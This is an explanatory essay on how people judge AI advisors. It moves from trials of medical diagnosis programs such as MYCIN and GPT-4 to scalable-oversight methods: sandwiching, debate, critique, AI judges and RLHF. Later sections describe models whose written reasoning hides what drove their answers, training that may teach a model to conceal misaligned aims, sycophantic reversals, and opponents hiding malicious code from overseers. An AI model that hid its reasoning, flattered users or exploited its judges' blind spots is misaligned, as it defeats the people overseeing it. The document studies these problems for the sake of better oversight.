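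The doctors also filled in a structured form for each patient, and some received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses had been right. To separate these effects from the computer's, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups. With forms alone, the first doctor's accuracy rose 11 percentage points, from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding computers raised it another eight points, to 64.8%, and with feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computers contributed about equally to the improvement.

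In a 1989 review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Graham Sutton accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced the system, but attributed much of the improvement to structured forms and some to feedback. Sutton also accused studies in the field of poor design, bias and selective reporting, and advised researchers to concentrate on the forms and feedback instead of the computer. A second article by Sutton that year, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported a test of the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

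The Scottish results are good evidence that the program should not have replaced the clinicians, but a less accurate advisor can still help a more accurate doctor. Suppose a doctor is right in 65% of cases and a program in 55%, and that their errors are independent. The program will offer a good correction in about 19% of all cases, where it is right and the doctor is wrong, and a bad one in about 29%, where it is wrong and the doctor is right. If the doctor adopts half of the good corrections and a tenth of the bad ones, the doctor's accuracy will rise from 65% to about 72%, but if the doctor adopts half of both, it will fall to about 60%. Sutton's comparison of accuracy therefore cannot show whether the program was useful, because that depends on which corrections doctors adopted.

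The 1986 trial addresses the question more directly. Its results support Sutton's view of the forms better than they support dismissing the computer, but they are not decisive. Adams and colleagues concede that people who know they are being studied may work harder, though they staggered the system's introduction across the four hospitals to allow for this. They also thought it too simplistic to credit the computer with the whole improvement, since the package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. The computer may have helped partly by giving doctors who expected a printed answer a reason to fill in the form carefully. Incorporation bias is also possible, because the reference standard was the diagnosis at discharge, and the surgical team may have known the program's answer by then.

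The program's first choice was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors had used it and the final diagnosis was known. This was far below its 91.8% accuracy in the 1971 series, in which more experienced doctors had examined the patients. It was only slightly above the 64.8% accuracy of junior doctors using forms and computers. The 68.2% and 64.8% figures come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that these junior doctors got much of the benefit the program could give them.

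As with MYCIN, inconvenience limited the program's use. Research assistants ran it in about 40% of the cases in which it was used, and 30% of the doctors who answered a survey found it too time-consuming when they were busy. Even so, 94% of the users who responded wanted it to be more widely available. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that of seven health districts in northwest England that introduced the system on trial in 1987, only two were still using it routinely after 12 months.

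### GPT-4 and the doctors who used it

Goh and colleagues studied the same question in two trials of GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes the first trial, published in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

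In the second trial, on managing patients' care, physicians scored 36% without the model and 43% with it, while the model alone scored 44%. Using the model closed seven points of the eight-point gap between unaided physicians and the model alone, compared with two points of an 18-point gap in the diagnosis trial.

One explanation is that advice on management is easier to accept. A doctor can add a forgotten test to a plan without giving anything up, but accepting a new diagnosis usually means abandoning an old one. Results for earlier programs fit this explanation. A systematic review of controlled trials from the 1990s found that programs advising on treatment or prevention improved practice in 33 of 45 trials, while programs for diagnosis did so in only one of five.

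The physicians may also have received worse advice than the 92% suggests. They had to decide what to ask GPT-4, just as the residents had to decide which findings to enter into QMR. If a physician asked only about a favored diagnosis, the model may never have proposed the right one. In that case, how well physicians judged the answers was only part of the problem, and giving the model the whole record would help.

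### Advice without asking

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya in which the model received each patient's record automatically. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o.

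The program read each record as the officer typed it and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers did not have to answer 50 questions or ask the program for help. The program cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. By 2025, the practical obstacles that MYCIN's builders described had largely disappeared, at least in clinics with electronic records.

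Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of patients in the other group, counting those who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or came to harm. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the likely effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

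A review of 2,000 visits, with six family physicians as the expert panel, showed that officers with the program were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan (the odds of each were about 1.7 times as high). But officers could copy the program's suggestions into the record, so better records do not prove that patients received better care.

The panel also examined 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Although the panel rated most of the advice safe and appropriate, it considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in only 284 cases.

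Officers who ignored the program can't account for all the bad decisions. Even if the panel objected to all 232 refusals, it must also have objected to at least 484 decisions to follow the advice fully or partly. At most 82 of those involved advice that the panel had not rated safe and appropriate, so in at least 402 an officer followed good advice at least partly and still made a decision the panel considered unjustified. Most likely, officers adopted part of a sound recommendation and left out something important. However, the panel had seen the program's advice and may have been too ready to fault officers who departed from it.

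### What a veto is worth

Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*, argues that computer diagnosis should only assist clinicians and never replace them, because diagnosis is a long process of questioning and testing rather than a single match between findings and a disease. The doctor can then reject any advice, but this protects patients only if the advice rejected is mainly bad.

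The arithmetic used for the Leeds program shows how much skill this takes when the advisor is better than the doctor. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time unaided, and that the advisor's errors are independent of the doctor's. The final accuracy is

doctor's accuracy + (good corrections adopted) − (bad corrections adopted)

with each term as a share of all cases.

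| What the doctor does with advice that differs from his own answer | Final accuracy if the advisor is right 90% of the time | Final accuracy if the advisor is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of it | 70% | 70% |
| Adopts half, whether good or bad | 80% | 84% |
| Adopts 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Adopts all of it | 90% | 98% |

The doctor in the third row judges advice well, and much better than an indiscriminate doctor. With the 90% advisor, this doctor makes about as many errors as one who always follows the advice. With the 98% advisor, the doctor's judgment more than triples the errors, from 2% to 6.8% of cases, because there are many good corrections to reject by mistake and few bad ones to catch. Even a doctor who caught every bad correction from that advisor could reject only about 5% of the good ones before making more errors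 than one who accepted them all.

An overseer may still want the veto, because some errors do more harm than others. In the last column, the doctor in the third row prevents advisor errors in 1.1% of cases and introduces errors of his own in 5.9%. His veto still reduces harm overall if the advisor's errors are, on average, more than about five times as harmful as his own. It reduces harm further if he tends to catch the advisor's most dangerous errors, but somebody would have to test whether he does.

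Neither the advisor's accuracy nor an improvement in the overseer's score shows how well the overseer can accept good advice and reject bad advice. In one study of residents, the program listed the correct diagnosis first in all three exercises, and between 20% and 65% of the residents, depending on the case, improved their lists after seeing it. The study showed that residents would accept good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice, because they received none. In the Kenyan trial, the panel found only 42 of the 1,000 outputs unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure precisely how often the officers rejected bad advice.

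Evaluators therefore need to measure how often overseers adopt good corrections and, separately, how often they adopt bad ones. Staged unblinding can supply both rates if evaluators also keep a copy of the advice, as Berner and colleagues did with QMR's screens. Evaluators also need enough bad advice, and an advisor that is right 98% of the time has to give about 5,000 pieces of advice to produce 100 bad ones. Evaluators can save time by planting errors, but people have to invent those errors, and overseers may spot them more easily than the ones a better advisor would make.

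## How do current oversight methods extend the expert panel?

One way to measure whether overseers accept good advice and reject bad advice is to have people who know less than the AI oversee it, then check the result against an answer key or the judgment of people who know more than the AI. Researchers on scalable oversight call this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups.

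### Separating the judges from the truth

Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, with medical advice among the examples. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain this example in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. GPT-3, an early language model, had been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or medical books. They might ask the same question in many ways and trust only the answers that stayed the same, although a consistent answer can still be wrong.

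In the full design, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that its answers are reliable. The experts examine the answers only after that. The researchers use the experts' findings to improve the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, without experts to catch mistakes.

| | MYCIN's third study | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the advice | MYCIN and the human prescribers | A model that knows more than the people overseeing it |
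| Who judges the advice | Eight specialists | Non-experts, often with the model's help |
| Who holds the truth | The same eight specialists | Experts or an answer key, kept out until the end |
| What the score measures | The quality of the advice, in specialists' eyes | How well the non-experts did as overseers |

The main improvement is in the middle rows of the table. In the MYCIN study, the evaluators' marks were the standard, so the scoring could not show that the evaluators were wrong. Sandwiching has overseers judge the advice and a different group set the standard, so it can reveal that the overseers approved bad advice.

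Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each group had five people and 100 multiple-choice questions, and participants could ask a chatbot anything. On both tasks, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The doctors in the first GPT-4 trial, by contrast, scored 16 points below the model they were using. The 2022 chatbot was much weaker than GPT-4, so people probably had more to contribute.

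These results leave out one person from each group. Without help, those two had scored 84% and 89%, while the others averaged 57% and 49%, and both had beaten the chatbot. Excluding them makes sense if the purpose is to study people who know less than the model, but an organization hiring overseers would have wanted those two most. Dropping overseers who did not need the chatbot resembles the INTERNIST-1 group's decision to drop patients its program could not diagnose.

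Sandwiching also works only while experts are better than the AI. With a superhuman advisor, no expert could grade the overseers' work, so the experiments cannot reproduce the situation they are meant to prepare for. Their value depends on whether a method that works across a small gap in ability also works across a large one.

### What the judge gets to read

The participants in that experiment could question the chatbot freely. Other methods control what the judge reads, and each addresses a different weakness of the old panels.

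In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge reads only its side. This helps a judge who lacks a relevant fact. A meningitis specialist who had missed the recent articles on flucytosine could have learned from a consultant why MYCIN's drug combination made sense. MYCIN's own explanations, which listed the rules behind a conclusion, were a simple form of consultancy. But a model can argue just as fluently for a wrong answer, and researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for comparing other methods.

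With a critique, the judge reads the answer and a second text that points out the answer's faults. These can include omissions, such as the tuberculosis that five of MYCIN's prescribers missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticize, so it is unclear whether critiques will improve faster than answers become harder to criticize.

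In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge reads both sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. The members of MYCIN's panel did not have to answer one another. When they split four to four over adding chloramphenicol, the study recorded only their votes. In a debate, each side would have had to give its reasons and respond to the other's.

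Early debate experiments often hid the relevant text from the judge while the debaters could quote from it. Debate beat consultancy in some of these experiments, but Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence rather than help weighing it, and a doctor who has the patient's whole record mainly needs help weighing the evidence.

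### A critique or a full debate

Elasky and colleagues had a model solve a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle and argue for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers checked the verdict against software tests or the puzzle's hidden answer. No model had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Many earlier experiments required this, which can make consultancy, where a single model advises the judge, look worse than it is.

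The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Model that solved and criticized | Judge | Change in points (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
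| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mainly because consultancy then worked better. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and they rejected about as many right ones. Consultancy had made judges more likely to agree with whatever they read.

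Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. For someone checking a single answer, one independent critique was as good as a debate and took less work.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also did less independent checking when they had a critic to read. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share that showed independent checking fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

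In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. We would expect this whether the judge checked each criticism carefully or simply believed the critic. The researchers favor the first explanation because these judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after reading a critic. But that figure leaves out the wrong verdicts, and a judge can work through a problem and still defer. Counting how often the judge followed the critic when the critic was wrong would be a more direct test. Evaluators need the same measure of how often doctors follow bad corrections.

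Either way, the judge ended up only about as good as the critic. To rely on such a judge, overseers would need a way to know that the critic was good.

### Letting the models settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge should not have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. In their method, two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

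The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. The advisors were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and two much weaker models acted as judges.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from two consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
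| For comparison: the stronger advisor's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, which did no better than choosing at random between the two advisors' answers. But on average, a judge who ignored the discussions and always took the stronger advisor's first answer would have done slightly better still. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution scored 56.5%, well below the stronger advisor's 64.4%. With the other pair, it scored 67.6%, a little above the stronger advisor's 64.9%, so the discussion may have helped there.

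In the cases Jiang and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers that the advisors agreed on, so it added almost nothing. The researchers present this as a strength, since a method that barely uses the judge will work with a weak one. But it is worrying as a form of oversight, because the judge would also have accepted nearly every wrong answer that the advisors agreed on. The researchers assume that the advisors are trying to find the truth and acknowledge that the method offers no special protection if the advisors are not.

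The choice of questions also favored the method. The test included only questions on which the advisors disagreed and exactly one of them was right, and the researchers needed the answer key to find these. This excluded every question that both advisors got wrong, including those where they made the same error. In real use, two advisors that gave the same wrong answer would have no disagreement to discuss.

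### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The ratings predict how often the overseer wins:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

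A player rated 400 points below an opponent should therefore win about one game in 11.

The researchers had language models play both overseer and opponent in four games. In one, the overseer judged a debate, and in another it looked for malicious code that the opponent had hidden in a program. For each game, they estimated how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability. Some games favored the overseer more than others, so a 400-point gap in general ability could mean a larger or smaller gap in the game.

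They then calculated what would happen if people oversaw AI in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which, once it passed, would oversee an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time.

With the best number of steps for a 400-point gap, the estimated chance of success was 9% to 14% in three of the games and 51.7% in debate. Debate's figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimates for all four games fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

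Encouragingly, on the main set of debate questions, more capable judges were better at finding the truth, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If this holds in general, improving the judge is worth the effort. But on another of the four sets, ability made little difference for either debaters or judges.

These projections are rough because Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the multi-stage results from straight lines fitted to them. The models tried to get past the overseer only because they were instructed to. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, so it partly reflects what people like. The study is still useful because it reports a whole curve, while the MYCIN study covered only one point on such a curve, with evaluators who knew about as much as the program.

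### If the answer key were a divided panel

Most of these experiments had an answer key, and weaker models usually stood in for human judges. Much medical advice can be checked only against the judgment of an expert panel, and two members of MYCIN's panel disagreed about 41% of the time. We can estimate how an answer key of that quality would affect the results.

Suppose each specialist is right equally often about yes-or-no questions and errs independently. For two of them to agree 59% of the time, each must be right about 71% of the time, since 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59. If one specialist's verdicts served as the key, a judge who was really right in a share q of cases would appear to be right in

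0.71q + 0.29(1 − q) = 0.29 + 0.42q

A perfect judge would score 71%, and differences between judges would shrink to 42% of their true size. A method that improved judges by 10 points would seem to improve them by about four, and researchers would need almost six times as many cases to detect it.

Large effects would still be visible. The chatbot's 36-point gain would appear as about 15 points. A 14-point gain would shrink to about six, which could easily be chance in a set of 120 puzzles. Debate's 51.7% would become 50.7%. These comparisons are rough because some experiments used multiple-choice questions or other scores. A bigger panel would help a good deal. The majority verdict of seven such specialists would be right about 89% of the time, so a 10-point gain would appear as nearly eight.

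Errors that the critic shares with the panel are worse than independent ones. If both have learned the same mistaken rule, the critic will persuade the judge to abandon a correct answer, and this will be scored as an improvement against the panel's answer key, making a harmful oversight method look helpful. In the programming experiment, the tests would have exposed a shared error, because the code either passed or failed them.

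A critique can be useful without the panel when it points out something the judge can check. For example, even a fairly inexperienced doctor can confirm that the plan never mentions tuberculosis. But a critic who objects that penicillin alone is too risky has only restated the panel's disagreement, which the judge is no better placed to settle than the eight specialists were.

Disagreement resolution could not be tested in its published form on the chloramphenicol question, because no answer key establishes that exactly one side is right. But finding the crux of the disagreement might be more useful there than on the exam questions. The two sides may have differed over how often an apparent case of meningococcal meningitis turns out to be an infection that penicillin does not treat. Hospital records could answer that. Or they may have agreed on the risk and differed over whether it justified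 the side effects of a second drug. Overseers would want to know which it was, and a method that pushes the models to agree could hide it from them.

### Building the experts into the judge

Even a divided panel is expensive, so developers have begun to stretch scarce expert time by building AI judges that apply experts' standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that makes such judges, builds them. Senior experts evaluate examples of AI output and explain their reasoning. Staff turn the explanations into written rules, other experts apply the rules to a set of examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels. The Stanford group also interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules, but it put the rules into the advisor rather than into a judge.

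The company tested its method on AI answers about the news. The AI judge had to classify the sources an answer cited, flag state-controlled outlets, and decide whether the answer was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. Pairs of experts agreed fairly well on these tasks (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.65 to 0.83). On a scale where 1 is perfect, the AI judge scored between 0.79 and 0.97 against the experts' settled verdicts.

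Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own methods for rating sources, without showing them any expert labels. The expert-based judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' methods. This is good evidence that a model cannot guess a panel's standards, but it doesn't show that the standards are right, because the panel's own rules defined what counted as a bad source. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

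Even if the experts had disagreed four times in ten, a senior expert would have chosen a single label for each disputed example. The judge would then apply that person's view to every similar case, with no sign that the panel had been split. The company plans to record such ambiguity instead of removing it.

An AI copy of the experts is most needed for judging advice whose results never become known, but experts have had the least chance to learn to judge such advice. The paper cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuitions are reliable when a field has regular patterns and gives experts enough feedback to learn them. Experts are more likely to get that feedback when the results of advice become known, but overseers can often score such advice directly.

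### An AI judge of AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a real panel that was this divided. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms independently. They agreed 86% of the time on correctness but only 59.9% of the time on significance, which had three levels.

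The scientists judged that 60.0% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct. As in the 1994 study, where doctors accepted diagnoses they had not thought of, it is unclear whether the experts recognized good points or were merely persuaded. The AI reviewers' format of a claim, quotations and comments also made their reviews easy to tell from the humans'.

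The researchers then tested whether AI judges could replace the scientists. GPT-5.4 matched a scientist's rating of significance 56.9% of the time, almost as often as a second scientist did. But agreement this low means that judges with many different standards could reach the same figure.

Both scientists rejected 36 of the 908 criticisms as incorrect, but GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of these, ten of them written by AI. Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge was too lenient toward AI-written criticisms because of their precise technical language, and too strict toward informal human ones. The numbers are small, and AI's share of the 13 should be compared with its share of all 36 rejected criticisms. If AI had written 28 of the 36, an impartial judge accepting 13 would also have accepted about ten from AI and three from humans.

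A comparison of two other sets of figures supports the suspicion of leniency. The researchers built a benchmark on 78 of the same papers, with an AI judge applying the scientists' three standards to AI reviews. Three of the AI reviewers appear in both the original study and the benchmark:

| AI reviewer | Criticisms that met all three standards, according to scientists | According to the AI judge |
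|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The AI judge ranked the three in the same order as the scientists did, but it widened GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro from about 10 points to about 36. Its instructions may explain part of the difference, because they defined any criticism that would genuinely improve the paper as significant. But that generous definition applied to every reviewer, and the judge was far more generous to some than to others. A developer could use these scores to rank the reviewers but not to estimate how often scientists would find their criticisms worthwhile.

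Adding more AI judges would not necessarily help. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one another about significance 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues have no direct evidence on whether the models' shared standard is better or worse than the scientists'. Dawid and Skene's method, which infers each judge's accuracy from patterns of agreement, would rate the three models as excellent and a scientist who joined them as poor, even if only the scientist had noticed a real error.

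## What changes when an advisor is trained on its judges' approval?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the advisor stays the same while people judge it. Yu and colleagues left MYCIN unchanged for the meningitis study, and nobody had trained it on the panel's ratings. MYCIN also could not tell a test from a real consultation, since it applied the same rules to whatever findings someone typed in. But developers train language models partly on approval, from people or from AI judges that stand in for people. Judgments much like the panel's own have therefore already shaped such an advisor before the panel sees it.

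MYCIN was also, in effect, slowly trained on approval, since its builders revised its rules whenever the specialists on the team found a fault. But somebody had to write each change as a medical rule, and the specialists who judged the meningitis study came from other institutions.

### What the Stanford group could vary

Because MYCIN's knowledge was a list of separate rules, its builders could change one part and rerun the program. They had particular doubts about the rules' numbers, called certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, reprints the group's 1976 email argument about them. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had adjusted the numbers until they worked with the program's formulas. After that, when he disliked the program's advice, he left the numbers alone and looked for missing medical information. William Clancey,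 then a student on the project, welcomed this, arguing that a rule would no longer be an independent piece of knowledge if people changed its number just to improve the program's results.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the precision of the certainty factors mattered by rerunning the ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. A five-step scale allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a two-step scale allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1.

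| Steps in the scale | Cases in which the list of likely organisms changed (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment changed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even with two steps, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so small errors had little chance to build up. One drug also works against many organisms. *The Problem of Evaluation* concludes that the exact numbers mattered less than the content of the rules. *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (Doyle, 1983) also notes that experiments had found such systems insensitive to the exact numbers, and that it was difficult to get experts to commit to particular ones.

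The test shows that the advice was stable, not that it was right, because rounding a rule's number would not have revealed that the rule was medically wrong. As its other safeguard, the group reran old cases after each change, but this could reveal new faults only in the kinds of cases its library contained.

The table also shows why evaluators might want to look beyond the final advice. With two steps, the list of organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. In the other six, MYCIN reached the same prescription from a different diagnosis, and a panel that saw only the drugs would have had no reason to change its marks. Yet an advisor that is right for the wrong reasons may go wrong on later cases. *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) argued that evaluators should judge a system's intermediate conclusions as well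 as its final answer. It proposed measuring both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the structure of the reasoning, which it treated as a sign of how well the approach would work in a larger field.

Judging the reasoning takes more of the evaluators' time and makes blinding harder, because a professor's notes do not look like a program's list of organisms and certainty factors. The evaluators in MYCIN's first study had to answer questions about intermediate steps, and they complained about the work.

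### Readable rules without reasons

Reading MYCIN's rules was of limited help because a rule could omit the reason for it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes an attempt to teach medical students with the rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The rule did not include a reason, because MYCIN could apply it without one. Doctors avoid the drug in young children because it settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, since blackened teeth are better than a fatal infection. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception, and a doctor who asked it WHY would not learn that one might be justified.

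The order of a rule's conditions also reflected knowledge that nobody had written down. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics, but the rule did not state this reason. When Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to unravel the rules. The authors were not always much help, because physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct.

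MYCIN's explanations were nevertheless accurate as far as they went. The rule on the screen was the one the program had used.

### What a language model's reasoning reveals

A language model's knowledge of tetracycline is spread over billions of numbers rather than written as rules that overseers can read, and researchers can so far trace only parts of how these numbers produce an answer. Overseers can instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. MYCIN could show which rules it had used but not explain the reasons behind them. A language model can readily explain why children should not take tetracycline, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its advice.

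In 2025, researchers tested whether language models' written reasoning shows what led to their answers by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. Models often switched to the hinted answer, and in most of those cases their written reasoning did not mention the hint. A chain of thought is still useful evidence, because models work through hard problems in it and sometimes state a bad plan. But Chandrasekaran's proposal assumes that the intermediate conclusions an evaluator sees are the ones that led to the answer, and somebody has to test that assumption when the advisor is a language model.

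Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a grader marks down reasoning that shows signs of a bad aim, the model may learn to leave out those signs while keeping the aim. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers this risk in a case where reasoning was graded by accident (CoT is chain of thought, and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). The review warns that such training might have suppressed evidence of misalignment, or aims the developers did not intend. A misaligned model might then come across chances to do harm and not mention them in its reasoning. The review also describes a possibility that would be harder to spot, in which the grader almost always ignores the reasoning but lets it shift the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases.

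Overseers can still vary a language model's inputs, as Clancey and Cooper varied MYCIN's numbers, but the results are often less reassuring. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that draft doctors' notes. An AI judge classified possible errors in the notes as real or not. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share classified as real from 9.3% to 79.0%.

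A user's opinion can change the advice too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. It also reports that people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased. Training on such people's ratings may reward models for giving in to users, which makes their advice unreliable.

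### How training finds the judges' blind spots

The usual way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a sample of the model's answers.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because people cannot rate all the answers that training requires.
3. The model produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds that score well more common.

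A reward model that predicts the judges' ratings well will also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose 60% of an advisor's answers are right, 30% contain an obvious mistake and 10% contain a hidden one. The judges approve 90% of the right answers and 90% of those with a hidden mistake, but only 10% of those with an obvious one. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate.

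| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 82% | 85% |
| Answers that the judges approve | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judges reject | 70% | 30% | 13% |

Training makes the advisor much more accurate, but the judges overlook nearly all the mistakes that remain. They are as skilled as before, but they now catch 13% of the wrong answers, down from 70%. More rounds of training would hardly help, and accuracy would never reach 86%, because the judges approve hidden mistakes as often as right answers.

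The outcome is worse if the judges slightly prefer answers with hidden mistakes, perhaps because these are written more confidently. If the judges approve 95% of these flawed answers, accuracy peaks at about 84% after two rounds and falls to 67% after 20, while approval keeps rising to about 92%. This training can make an advisor's errors correlate with its judges' errors even if they shared none at the start.

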